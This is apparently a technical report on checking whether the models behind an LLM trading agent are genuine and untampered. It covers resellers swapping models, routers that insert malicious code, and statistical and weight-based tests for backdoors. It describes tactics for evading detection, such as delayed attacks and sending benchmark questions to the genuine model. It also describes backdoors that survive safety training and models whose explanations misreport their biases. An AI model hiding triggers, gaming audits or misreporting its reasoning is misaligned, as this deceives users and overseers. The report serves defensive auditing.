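In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) compared live services with genuine copies of the same models that they ran on their own hardware. For each of 100 prompts, they took one answer from the service and 100 from the genuine copy, then checked whether the service's answer looked typical of the copy's. Llama-3.2-3B differed from the genuine copy in 96% and 99% of repeated trials at the two providers tested. Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, each tested at one provider, differed in fewer than a third of trials.

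A difference doesn't prove fraud. An older test flagged the Mistral service every time because its answers lacked a space at the beginning. Restoring the space cut the flag rate to 21%.

In controlled experiments, Zhu and colleagues' test reliably detected hidden instructions that switched off a model's safety training, but it usually missed models compressed to 8 bits. The hidden instructions were present in every altered request, whereas an instruction that takes effect only for one ticker symbol would leave nearly all test answers unchanged.

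The worst results come from unofficial resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined "shadow APIs", which resell models such as GPT-5 at a discount or in countries where the developers don't offer them. They tested eight models at each of three popular resellers. Of these 24 endpoints, 11 gave answers that matched a different model better than the advertised one. GPT-5 from two resellers looked like GLM-4-9B, a much smaller open model.

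In a controlled test, the method wrongly flagged 3% of endpoints that served the advertised model, so false positives would account for about one of the 11 at most. Two resellers apparently answered requests for Gemini 2.0 Flash with the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash, so not every mismatch was a downgrade.

Passing the identity test didn't mean an endpoint worked properly. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.8% on medical exam questions when Zhang and colleagues bought it directly from Google and about 37% at all three resellers, yet the test identified it as the right model each time. They couldn't determine the cause from outside. Their results cover three resellers chosen partly for popularity and provide little evidence about official services or brokers such as OpenRouter.

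A swapped model can also score close to the original on an easy benchmark. One reseller appeared to be selling Qwen2.5-7B as GPT-4o-mini. The two models differ by less than two percentage points on a set of science questions, but on a mathematics competition GPT-4o-mini scores 14% and Qwen2.5-7B scores 3%.

Asking the model what it is doesn't help. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) gave three other models a hidden instruction to say they were Llama, and the models generally complied. Cai and colleagues also describe how an operator could recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model, or use the cheaper model for a fraction of requests.

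Newer methods address some of these evasions. *API-TAIL* (2026) tests for services that swap the model in only 10% of answers. It caught at least 69% of such cases in 13 of 16 settings and raised false alarms in no more than 6.9% of trials at any of 26 honest endpoints. *AgentProv* (2026) compares models by the tools they choose rather than by their wording, and it distinguished all 630 pairs of model versions tested. Both methods need many requests, and neither result shows that either method would detect a single rating altered on one day.

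### Routers that rewrite answers

A router can tamper with an answer even if the company running the model is honest. Encryption doesn't prevent this. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the user's encrypted connection ends at the router, which opens a separate one to the model provider. The router therefore holds the whole exchange as readable text.

Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Is Mine*, looked for routers that abuse this position. They bought access to 28 routers from online shops and collected 400 free ones from public communities. Nine of the 428 (about 2%), including one paid service, inserted malicious code into the answers. Seventeen used decoy Amazon cloud credentials that the researchers had sent through them, and one emptied a decoy cryptocurrency wallet.

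Two of the nine tried to avoid detection. According to the article *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, one behaved normally for the first 50 requests, and the other attacked only coding agents that ran without human approval on projects in certain programming languages. A TradingAgents run takes at least a dozen requests, so a user could finish three or four trial runs within those 50 requests.

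The sample came from cheap and free services, so established companies may well do better. But an honest operator can also lose control of its router. In March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a router program that many people run themselves, according to *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026). Both versions stole credentials and wallets.

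Fu and colleagues also tested whether agents detect a router's changes. They prepared 400 malicious changes for four coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex. Some changes replaced the model's whole answer, and others added an action. The most thorough also rewrote the explanation to match. Without extra protection, the agents stopped none of the attacks. Lists of permitted commands and a second model that reviewed the answers helped in some cases, but neither gave full protection.

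The researchers didn't test trading agents, but an attack on one would need a smaller change, such as a different rating, ticker symbol or order size. A list of permitted commands wouldn't catch that, because the agent is supposed to buy stocks.

### What the user can check

A user with a local file can check several things that an endpoint hides.

| | Model file on the user's computer | Remote endpoint |
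|---|---|---|
| Chat template | The user can read it and compare it with the developer's | Hidden |
| Weights | The user can keep a copy and confirm that it hasn't changed | The user can only compare answers, ideally with those of a genuine copy |
| Sampling code | The user chooses the program and can repeat a run in another one | Hidden |
| Different treatment of users | The file is the same for everyone who downloads it | The operator can vary it by customer, date or request |
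| Prompts | They stay on the computer, unless other software sends them out | The operator can read them |

Some services also return the probability of each word in the output. In March 2025, seven of the 11 providers that Cai and colleagues surveyed offered at least some of these probabilities. The probabilities make a swapped model easier to detect, but the operator under suspicion supplies them, and an attack on the sampling step can leave them unchanged.

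An enclave can give a remote user firmer evidence of which program is running. The processor signs a statement identifying the exact program, and the user's software checks it before sending the prompt. Xie and colleagues built a router this way that blocked all four kinds of router attack they tried and added about six milliseconds per request. Somebody still has to read the program and confirm that it is harmless, because the signature only identifies it. The design also assumes that the provider and the model behind the router can be trusted. If the model had a backdoor, the router would deliver its recommendation unchanged.

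## How much can testing a model's answers reveal?

The user in the Nvidia example has the model file, clean software to run it and, from the model card, the name of the open model the publisher started from. That is enough for differential testing, which means giving both models the same questions and looking for differences that honest fine-tuning doesn't explain.

### Running both models on the same inputs

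TradingAgents fetches fresh prices and headlines for every run, so two runs an hour apart already differ. The tester therefore has to save the inputs once and replay them. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, does this on a large scale, with a benchmark that replays three periods of the US stock market from files that never change. A home user can do a smaller version:

1. Save the financial reports, prices and headlines for several hundred stocks, but leave out analysts' ratings. *Fin-Bias* (2026) found that models tend to follow ratings in their input, so the test would partly measure the analysts.
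2. Run the custom model and its claimed base model on these inputs, with the same chat template, compression and randomness setting. Clear the log of past decisions before each run.
3. Exchange the company names, keep the financial figures, and run both models again.
4. Change the dates, and include some in the coming months and years.
5. Record every rating and every request to use a tool.

In a full run, each model writes its own analyst reports, so the two portfolio managers read different text by the final step. The tester can also give both models the same saved debate and compare only the verdicts to find out where a difference arises.

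Some differences will appear even if the publisher is honest, because any fine-tuning changes a model's answers. Karlsen and Eilertsen's models, for example, became worse at spotting one user's malicious alerts after training on clean data. If someone trustworthy has tuned the same base model for finance, their version is a useful third model in the comparison.

### What ordinary models prefer

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Your AI, Not Your View*, measured the preferences of six ordinary models on 427 large US stocks. For each stock, the model read equal numbers of invented arguments for buying and for selling, each predicting a 5% price move, and had to choose one or the other. The researchers asked ten times per stock, with the arguments in random order, and calculated:

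score = |buy answers − sell answers| / 10

A score of 1 means the model gave the same answer every time. Llama4-Scout averaged between 0.75 and 0.96, depending on the industry, and GPT-4.1 between 0.34 and 0.48. A model that answered at random would average about 0.25, since ten coin flips rarely split evenly.

Four of the six models scored significantly higher for some groups of larger companies than for smaller ones. Lee and colleagues interpret this as a preference for large companies, but the score ignores direction, so a model that always output "sell" for large companies would get the same result.

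*Your AI, On a Dial* (Park, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on five open models, using a score that shows direction, from −1 (always sell) to +1 (always buy). The last column converts this score into a share of buy answers.

| Model | Score | Buy answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout | +0.623 | 81% |
| Qwen3-8B | +0.575 | 79% |
| DeepSeek-R1-14B | +0.095 | 55% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.000 | 50% |
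| Mistral-24B | −0.029 | 49% |

If the model in the Nvidia example came from Qwen3-8B, it could recommend buying 79% of the time when the evidence was balanced, even if nobody had tampered with it. A user who expected 50% would wrongly suspect the publisher of tampering.

*Exposing Product Bias in LLM Investment Recommendation* (2025) reports that seven models consistently favoured particular products, such as Apple stock. *ESG Beliefs of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models favour companies with strong environmental and social records more than human investors do. Because these preferences vary so much between models, the tester should compare the custom model with its own base model, not with an average from the literature.

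### Exchanging company names

A company's name alone can change an honest model's decision. In *From Knowing to Doing*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave a model only price data for Chinese stocks. When the data included ticker symbols, the model called one stock a "defensive blue-chip" and recommended buying more. When the researchers hid the symbols but kept the numbers, it declined to trade in all 25 cases.

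The benchmark can hide the company's name, the date, both or neither. It also translates names in tool requests and results so the real ones can't reappear. A tester who finds a strange rating can compare the four versions to see whether it depends on the company or the date. To find out which company benefits, the tester has to use real names.

*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this kind, in which a user says they are thinking of investing in an AI company and asks how likely the AI bubble is to burst within five years. Only the company's name changes. Claude models gave a lower probability when the company was Anthropic, which makes Claude, than when it was a competitor. GPT models showed no bias toward OpenAI, and Gemini was slightly biased against Google.

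Betley and colleagues could see the bias only by comparing many answers, since no single answer shows whether the name affected it. The models' explanations were also unreliable. In another task, Claude models often claimed to ignore a consideration that measurably changed their estimates. Telling a model it was being evaluated reduced such bias on average, so test prompts should look exactly like live ones.

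A custom model will usually inherit some favouritism from its base. The tester therefore needs the part that the base doesn't share:

excess = (custom model's gap between target and other names) − (base model's gap)

Here is an invented example, with the same financial figures under every name:

| | Buy answers, target company | Buy answers, other companies | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 56% | 50% | 6 points |
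| Custom model | 71% | 60% | 11 points |

The custom model recommends the target company 15 percentage points more often than the base model. But it recommends every company 10 points more often, possibly because it was trained on optimistic analyst reports, so only 5 points are specific to the target.

The exchanged companies should be similar in size and industry. If a power company's accounts appear under Nvidia's name, either model may react to the mismatch. The tester also has to replace the names of products and executives, or the headlines will reveal the real company.

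### Comparing tool requests

A bias can affect an agent's research before it affects the rating. In one of Park and colleagues' experiments, Qwen3-8B wrote its own queries to search a company's earnings call, chose which passages to open and then wrote a short memo. When the researchers adjusted one value inside the running model to remove its strong tendency to buy, the share of queries for bad news rose by 88%, and the emphasis on bad news in the passages it opened rose by 41%. Someone who read only the original memos would have seen recommendations that matched their evidence, without knowing what the model hadn't looked for.

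A tester can compare the two models' searches in the same way as their ratings. A single unexplained command or unknown internet address is reason enough to stop using the model, without any statistical analysis.

If the agent can place orders, the tester should check what happened to the account as well as what the model wrote. Chen and colleagues judge attacks by the final state of a simulated environment, for example whether an unauthorised payment went through. Agents built with two of the frameworks they tested frequently carried out a harmful action and then refused it, so a tester reading only the text would have counted some successful attacks as refusals. A tester can check an investment agent's actions in the same way by using a practice account that can be reset after each run.

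### How many answers are enough?

Suppose the base model recommends buying in 50% of cases and the custom model in 55%. The number of decisions needed from each model to detect the difference is:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

p₁ and p₂ are the two shares, 0.50 and 0.55. z₁ = 1.645 limits false alarms to 5% in a one-sided test, which looks only for an increase. z₂ = 0.842 gives the test 80% power, meaning it will detect a real increase of this size four times out of five. The first factor is 2.487², or about 6.18, and the brackets contain 0.25 + 0.2475 = 0.4975. Dividing their product by 0.05² gives about 1,230 independent decisions per model.

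| Rise in buy answers | Decisions needed per model |
|---|---|
| 50% to 70% | 70 |
| 50% to 60% | 300 |
| 50% to 55% | 1,230 |
| 50% to 52% | 7,700 |
| 50% to 51% | 31,000 |

The name test compares four percentages instead of two, so a 5-point excess takes about 2,470 decisions in each of the four groups.

The tester can use fewer inputs because both models read the same ones. McNemar's test, which Park and colleagues use to compare benchmark results, counts only the inputs on which two models disagree. If the models disagree on 20% of inputs, about 490 shared inputs are enough to detect the 5-point rise.

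Running Nvidia 1,230 times would not be enough, though. It would show very precisely how often the model recommends Nvidia on one set of data, and nothing about other stocks. Answers about the same stock tend to agree, so each repeat adds less information than a new stock would. With m answers per stock and a correlation of ρ between them, a rough correction is:

effective number = total answers / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

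Ten answers on each of 123 stocks make 1,230 in total. If ρ is 0.5, they are worth only about 224 independent ones.

Park and colleagues collected about 8,500 answers per model, roughly 20 for each stock, and calculated their margins of error by resampling whole stocks. Gemma's margin was ±0.040, whereas 8,500 independent answers would have given about ±0.021. Gemma's answers therefore gave about as much precision as 2,400 independent ones.

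A tester who checks 427 companies separately to see which ones the model favours, with a 5% false-alarm rate per test, would flag about 21 by chance. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% by the number of tests. Detecting a 5-point rise in buy answers for one company then takes about 4,070 answers per model instead of 1,230, each based on different data about that company. A strong backdoor that raises buy answers from 50% to 90% can be detected with about 45 answers per company, even with the correction.

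The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is less strict and limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged companies. The tester can also start with a loose threshold and then retest the flagged companies on new data, which will remove most chance results.

### Triggers the test doesn't meet

These calculations assume that the manipulation is active during the test. If a backdoor has a trigger that appears in a fraction q of the test prompts, the chance of meeting it at least once in n prompts is:

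chance = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If a trigger appears in 1 of 10,000 prompts, a tester needs to try about 30,000 prompts to have a 95% chance of encountering it at least once. At ten seconds per answer, that takes about three and a half days of computing.

The same arithmetic applies when the tester finds nothing. If a model misbehaves at rate r, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour in n independent tests is (1 − r)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when r is about 3/n. After 30,000 clean answers, the tester can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 on similar prompts. A user who analyses ten stocks on each of 250 trading days makes 2,500 runs a year. With at least a dozen model-driven steps per run, that is at least 30,000 steps, and at a rate of 1 in 10,000, about three of them would still go wrong.

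Even if the test does meet the trigger, the tester may overlook a single undeserved Overweight among 30,000 answers.

If the trigger never appears in the test prompts, q is zero and the tester has no chance of encountering it, however many prompts they run. The 3/n limit doesn't help either, because it applies only to prompts drawn in the same way as the test prompts. For example, thirty thousand clean answers about past dates provide no such limit for a date next year.

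A tester can do better than random sampling by listing possible triggers and trying each one. Covering every US-listed company takes several thousand prompts, and covering a year of future dates takes a few hundred. Trying every pairing of 5,000 companies with 250 trading days would take much longer, about 145 days for 1.25 million prompts at ten seconds each. Nobody can list every phrase that might appear in a future press release. The publisher knows the trigger and can choose one that ordinary tests leave out, so finding it may require looking inside the model.

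### Why benchmarks and backtests are weak evidence

A benchmark can miss a bias that is always active. Park and colleagues adjusted their five models to scores of −0.3, 0 and +0.3, which correspond to answering "buy" 35%, 50% and 65% of the time. Across seven benchmarks, two of them financial, no result moved by more than 1.60 percentage points, and no decline was statistically significant after correction. The benchmarks tested knowledge, reading and arithmetic, and a model can do well on all three while preferring to buy.

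Benchmark results are not even a good guide to trading performance. *Can Blindfolded LLMs Still Trade?* (2026) cites an earlier study in which models that excelled on fixed tests did worse in live trading.

A backtest measures trading more directly, but luck strongly affects the result. Wang ran 91 backtests with six models, covering 2020, 2022 and most of 2026. Two runs of the same model that differed only in the random seed, which fixes a run's random choices, ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. The best and worst models of 2026 were only 8.7 points apart.

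Most of the returns also had little to do with choosing stocks. In the median run, exposure to the market and to common styles, such as growth stocks, accounted for 78% of the return. The rest, called alpha, was not statistically significant in any run. A model with a planted bias toward buying would hold more stock, so it could look better in a rising market than one without that bias.

Separating out the market's effect doesn't make a small planted loss much easier to detect. In Wang's runs, which each lasted about a year, alpha had a standard error of about 7.2 percentage points, so it would still take about 52 years to distinguish a loss of 2 points a year from chance.

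Backtests can also give the model information from the future. Wang tested a simple rule of buying after good company news and selling short after bad news. The rule earned 0.32% per trade when he matched headlines to prices by calendar date, which allowed trades at the 4 p.m. close on news published that evening. It lost 0.067% per trade when trades could occur only after publication.

The model may also remember what happened to a stock. Wang (2026), in *The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training*, gave GPT-5.6 Luna only a ticker symbol and dates, and asked whether the stock would beat the market around an earnings announcement. The model was right 59.2% of the time for announcements before the end of its training data and 53.3% for later ones.

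Researchers reduce this problem by hiding names and dates. *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* (2026), for example, tests replacing every company and ticker with a numbered placeholder. Hiding names makes sense for measuring skill, but it also removes the company name that might trigger a backdoor. A user who wants to measure skill and check for backdoors therefore needs two tests, one with the names hidden and one with them visible.

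### What a pass entitles the user to believe

Suppose the user runs both models on 1,230 varied inputs and finds no significant difference in their ratings and no unexplained tool requests. A general rise of 5 points or more in buy answers is then unlikely. The test would still miss a 5-point rise one time in five and a 2-point rise about three times in four.

By the 3/n rule, unexplained tool requests occur in fewer than about 0.24% of similar prompts. Up to 3% of twelve-step runs could still contain one.

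A test of this size would probably catch some of the models that researchers have built. Pallakonda and colleagues' date-triggered model also stole data on 0.7% of requests with the wrong date, so about 430 suitable requests would give a 95% chance of seeing at least one theft. Dong and colleagues' adapter named the planted company in more than nine of ten answers to its trigger question, so a few such questions would be enough. The test would probably miss a backdoor that activates only for one company on one future date.

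A test result applies only to the exact file, chat template and software that the user tested. If the user tested the model through an endpoint, the result applies only to the answers received, since the operator can change the model at any time.

If a model passes, its user can reasonably believe that it has no large, frequent bias on inputs like those in the test. The model could still have a backdoor, and testing it with more prompts of the same kind wouldn't rule that out.

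## Can hidden behaviour be found in the weights or trained away?

A user who has the model file can also look inside it for signs of a trigger, or train the model further to try to erase the planted behaviour without finding it. Researchers have made both approaches work, but mostly on backdoors much cruder than a slanted stock rating.

### Making a model repeat its training data

Language models memorise parts of the text they learn from. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, use this to find triggers. Their scanner, which Microsoft presented in February 2026, needs the model's weights but no example of the trigger. It works in four steps:

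1. Give the model only the marker that its chat template puts before a user's message, and let it continue. With no question to answer, a backdoored model often reproduces the examples that planted the backdoor. Repeat this with 510 combinations of randomness settings.
2. Collect the strings that recur in the outputs.
3. Put each string in front of a few ordinary questions and score the model's reaction.
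4. Check whether any of the ten most suspicious strings changes the model's answers drastically.

In simplified form, the score in step 3 is:

score = a × attention + b × randomness + c × log(probability of the normal answer)

A low attention score is suspicious because it means the question's text fragments draw only weakly on the suspected trigger. The backdoored models had low scores because they processed the trigger almost separately from the question. The trigger also made the output less random and the normal answer less probable.

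The researchers tested 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. The scanner caught 36 of the 41 that answered the trigger with a fixed hostile sentence, and five of the six that wrote insecure code. For Llama 3.1 8B, about the size of the model in the Nvidia example, it caught 10 of 12 in the first group and two of three in the second. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that is a small sample. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still pass all 13 about 5% of the time.

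The scanner doesn't have to recover the whole trigger. In the smallest model, a single fragment of the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that two backdoored 7-billion-parameter models also responded to words other than the original trigger.

A finance-tuned model would be a harder case. About half of the training examples in Bullwinkel and colleagues' experiments were poisoned, whereas Boisvert and colleagues needed only 100 in 4,000. Memorisation may be much weaker at such low rates. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* reports only weak evidence of it in a model backdoored for the study, with the trigger in about 5% of the training data.

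The last step also depends on what kind of harm the user expects. The scanner measured how similar the answers to different questions became when testing for the hostile sentence, and counted vulnerabilities when testing for insecure code. Someone would have to write a third measure for investment advice, such as the share of Overweight ratings. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) acknowledges that the scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed response. A trigger that makes a plausible rating slightly more likely would leave much fainter signs. The paper recommends using the scanner alongside other defences.

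### Subtracting one model's weights from another's

A user who knows the base model can subtract its weights from the custom model's. The difference contains everything that fine-tuning changed, including any backdoor. But fine-tuning changes nearly all the weights a little, and most of those changes are unrelated to any backdoor.

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looks for text fragments to which the changed weights react unusually strongly. For each fragment k in the model's vocabulary, the method calculates:

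strength(k) = average of ‖ΔW × x(k)‖

ΔW is the difference between a weight table in the suspect model and the same table in a trusted reference model. x(k) is the list of numbers that represents the fragment when it reaches that table, and the double bars mean the length of the result. The average covers a few tables in the same layer.

This number is nearly useless by itself, because some fragments score high after any fine-tuning. Between two unrelated clean models, the scores had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares the suspect with at least five clean fine-tuned versions of the same base:

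z(k) = (strength(k) − average in clean models) / standard deviation in clean models

The method calculates z at several places in the early layers, takes each fragment's highest value, and selects the fragment whose value is largest.

In all 14 models with an ordinary backdoor, that fragment, one of about 50,000 in the vocabulary, belonged to the trigger. Once corrected for differences in update size, the method flagged none of six clean models. However, the 14 models shared only six trigger phrases, and each had fewer than 400 million parameters. Khilar cites related methods that classify adapters as clean or poisoned. The accuracy of those methods fell from perfect at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 at 7 billion, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing.

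An attacker who knows the method can defeat it without making the backdoor less reliable. Khilar trained backdoored models with a penalty on the trigger's strength. The method then failed for both trigger phrases at every penalty setting, while the backdoor still worked every time. In each of the eight models, the trigger still ranked first in at least one place in the weights, so a better way of combining results across places might recover it.

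The method also ignores fragments with fewer than three letters and anything that isn't alphabetic, so in an investment agent it would miss a date written in digits and might miss a short ticker symbol.

### Reading activations while the model runs

Activations are the numbers a model computes while it processes a particular text. A linear probe turns the activations h at one point in the model into a single score:

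score = w · h + b

Researchers set w and b using pairs of contrasting examples, so that a high score means the model is about to misbehave. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites probes with an AUROC above 99% on sleeper agents, which are models with a backdoor like those described below. AUROC is the chance that a random triggered prompt scores higher than a random ordinary one. Some of these probes used general examples that didn't contain the trigger.

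A probe can only react when the trigger is present, so it is more useful as an alarm during live use than as a test beforehand. Even a very good probe can produce mostly false warnings. In the earlier example, the agent takes 30,000 model-driven steps a year and the backdoor activates in 1 of every 10,000. If the probe catches every activation but also flags 1% of normal steps, the user gets about 300 false warnings and three real ones a year.

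A general probe probably wouldn't detect a slanted rating. The abstract of *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, a benchmark of detection methods, reports that activation patterns linked to backdoors consistently differ from those behind bad behaviour that occurs without a trigger. A probe built from ordinary examples of dishonest advice might therefore miss dishonest advice that comes from a backdoor.

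A user who can detect a trigger may still be unable to switch the behaviour off. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined backdoors that make a model change language. The researchers split the model's activations into simpler features and could recognise triggered prompts almost perfectly. Yet removing many of the features that detected the trigger rarely stopped the language change. They had more success with features in the residual stream, the running set of numbers that every layer reads and adds to.

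*Detecting Hidden Behaviors* describes a method that needs no examples of bad behaviour. The researchers train a public model to imitate the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger, so the public model learns the suspect model's normal behaviour but not its hidden behaviour. The researchers then give both models a wider range of prompts and measure how much their activations differ. Prompts close to the trigger should produce the largest differences.

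They tried this on backdoored models built from Qwen2.5-7B, among others, using 518 groups of ten prompts. One model quoted a fictional villain whenever a user was obsessive about Harry Potter. The average gap for its trigger prompts was about 204 standard deviations above the ordinary level. Another model gave slanted political advice only if the user both claimed to work for the federal government and asked for a policy position. Its average gap was about 7 standard deviations above the ordinary level for trigger prompts, compared with 3.7 for prompts that nearly matched the trigger. The second case is closer to an investment backdoor that needs both a particular company and a particular date.

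The method ranks prompts but doesn't show whether anyone tampered with the model, and some prompts will top the list even for a model that nobody altered. The researchers deliberately included a few topics near the triggers in the pool, reasoning that any large collection would contain them. If a user's prompts never mention the target company, there is no gap for the method to find.

A date trigger is hard to find even for someone who already knows what the backdoor does. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a known bad action to a trigger based on meaning, such as a certain year. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

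### Audits of planted objectives

In an alignment audit, investigators look for a hidden behaviour without knowing what it is. Researchers at Anthropic ran one in 2025, and *Detecting Hidden Behaviors* describes such audits as feasible but labour-intensive.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) later automated some of this labour in *AuditBench*. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours that it doesn't disclose when asked, and had an AI investigator examine them with different sets of tools. The most effective tools used other language models to write many varied prompts for the model being examined. This suggests that a user with limited time may learn more from better prompts than from studying activations.

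One of the 14 behaviours is a secret loyalty to a country. This resembles a model quietly favouring one fund issuer, so these audits may be the closest published test of a constant bias. The investigator had much more success with models trained on invented documents than with models trained on demonstrations of the behaviour. Extra training against disclosure made the audits harder, and a dishonest publisher could add that training too.

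*Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* reports that some techniques can flag a poisoned model, but none reliably finds the backdoor itself. Audits that search for it tend to find jailbreaks instead, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. Models without backdoors have jailbreaks too, so finding one is weak evidence that the publisher planted a backdoor.

### What "Sleeper Agents" found

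In January 2024, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published *Sleeper Agents*, the best-known study of whether training can remove a backdoor. They planted the two backdoors already mentioned, a hostile sentence triggered by a marker and insecure code triggered by a year, and then gave the models standard safety training.

According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the planted behaviour could survive supervised fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and adversarial training, in which developers search for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and teach the model to answer them properly. Some models learned to recognise their real trigger more precisely, which made them look safer in tests while the backdoor still worked.

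The backdoors may still have left other signs. Bullwinkel and colleagues rebuilt the insecure-code experiment with newer models and tried prompts that gave no year. About 41% of the answers from Phi-4-mini and 70% from Llama 3.1 8B still contained vulnerabilities, which a tester who tried only the "safe" year would have missed.

Later methods have also removed backdoors more successfully. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites targeted latent adversarial training, which improved removal in the tested models without knowledge of the trigger, though the trainers still have to know which behaviour they want to remove. This method pushes the model's activations towards the unwanted behaviour during training, rather than searching for a bad prompt, and teaches the model to answer well anyway. *From Poisoned to Aware* uses reinforcement learning to make a poisoned model output its own trigger, which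 a defender can then use against the backdoor.

The 2024 finding therefore still holds for ordinary safety training, but it doesn't show that every kind of training will fail.

### Why clean examples often leave the backdoor in place

Further fine-tuning changes the weights by small steps:

new weights = old weights − step size × gradient of the error on the training examples

The gradient measures how each weight affects the error on the training examples. If none of those examples contains the trigger, the model's triggered answers don't contribute to the error, so training doesn't directly correct them. They change only if the backdoor depends on weights that training on the clean examples also changes. If the model already answers the clean examples well, even those changes are small.

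Khilar's experiments show how unpredictable this side effect is. In one, Khilar trained a backdoor into the later layers while keeping the early layers fixed, then trained the early layers on clean data. All 20 GPT-2 models kept the backdoor, but one Qwen model lost it completely. In another, adding a separate clean model's weight changes to 13 layers destroyed the backdoor in four of eight models, while random changes of the same size destroyed it in none.

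*AutoBackdoor* compares several ways of removing a backdoor from Llama 3.1 8B after the model was trained on 200 poisoned examples. One backdoor makes the model recommend McDonald's when the user mentions fast food, and the other makes it claim that McDonald's is a famous AI company. The table shows how often each attack still succeeded after each removal method.

| Defence | Recommendation | False claim |
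|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 98% |
| Further fine-tuning | 73% | 69% |
| Pruning (deleting selected weights) | 71% | 79% |
| CleanGen (correcting the output as the model writes) | 76% | 90% |
| CROW (training for more consistent activations between layers) | 90% | 93% |

The recommendation figures probably overstate how much of the backdoor remained, because an untampered model would also often mention McDonald's when asked about fast food, and the comparison doesn't include one. The false claim is better evidence, since an ordinary model would almost never make it. It still appeared in 69% of cases after fine-tuning.

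The paper's results on further fine-tuning don't support its claim that automatically generated triggers are harder to remove than handwritten ones. After that fine-tuning, the four handwritten attacks on the false-claim task still succeeded in 74% to 79% of cases, slightly more often than the automatic one.

Fine-tuning works better at removing a backdoor if the clean examples pair the trigger with an honest answer. A user who suspects a company-name trigger could train the model on honest analyses of every US-listed company, but this might still miss a trigger that also requires a certain date. The user also couldn't confirm that the backdoor was gone without knowing its trigger.

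### Backdoors that nobody can detect

Goldwasser and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that some backdoors are undetectable in principle, with separate results for inspectors who see only a model's answers and for those who have the whole model.

The proof that a backdoor can't be found from a model's answers alone uses digital signatures, which are created with a secret key and checked with a public procedure. The altered model checks each input for a valid signature and misbehaves only if it finds one. An inspector without the key would have to forge a signature to find such an input, and cryptographers assume no efficient program can do that. This method can add a backdoor to any model.

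If the inspector also has the weights and training data, the proof covers only particular learning methods that start from random calculations. The attacker replaces the random numbers with ones that contain a hidden pattern. According to Khilar's summary, this result applies to simple two-layer networks. It assumes that two mathematical problems, continuous learning with errors and sparse principal component analysis, are too hard for any efficient program. Both involve distinguishing random data that has a faint hidden structure from data that doesn't. Later proofs extend the idea to image models and some deeper networks.

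These proofs don't cover the usual way of planting a backdoor in a language model. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers an attacker who can influence the model only through the labels in the training data, which mark the inputs that should activate the backdoor. If training on a set of labelled examples S installs the backdoor, a defender can run the same training:

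h(x) = B(Train(S), x)

Train(S) is the trained model, and B checks whether the backdoor activates on the input x. So h predicts which inputs are triggers about as accurately as the backdoor works. An attacker therefore cannot train a trigger rule into the model if the rule is too hard for the defender to learn from examples.

Kaneko tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the secret rule was easy, the attacker's and defender's success rose together, but when it was cryptographically hard, neither did better than chance.

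The defender in this proof has as many labelled examples as the attacker used, including examples of the trigger. The Nvidia user has no such examples, so the proof doesn't help them find the trigger. The publisher also controls the weights, so it isn't limited to poisoning data. Kaneko cites a 2024 construction by Draguns and colleagues that writes a secret check directly into a model's weights.

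An attacker who used signatures in an investment agent would have to get a signed text into its input, for example through a press release. A plain ticker symbol is a much weaker trigger because anyone who enters it activates the backdoor. The theorem shows that no efficient test that looks only at a model's answers can catch every possible backdoor, but a publisher who uses a simpler backdoor can still get caught.

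### What the Nvidia user could run

Ollama returns text but not attention patterns or activations, so most of these methods need research software such as Transformers.

Comparing weights is nearly impossible if the file is compressed to four bits per weight. Rounding to four bits typically changes the weights by several percent, while clean fine-tuning changed them by only about 0.1% of their overall size in Khilar's models. To make the comparison, the user would have to ask the publisher for the uncompressed weights. The costs in the table are rough estimates for a model with 8 billion weights.

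| Method | What the user needs besides the model | Cost | Would it find a constant bias? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | A way to measure slanted ratings | About 85 minutes for the 510 outputs at ten seconds each, plus scoring | No, because there is no trigger to reconstruct |
| Weight comparison | The base model and six clean fine-tuned versions of it | 128 GB of model files and up to 16 hours of computing | Perhaps, if the bias favours one name |
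| Probe | Examples of honest and dishonest advice | Little computing, but it has to run during live use | Probably not, because the model has no unbiased state for comparison |
| Activation matching | A public model and about 10,000 ordinary prompts | A training run, probably on a rented graphics card | Perhaps, but honest finance training also causes gaps |
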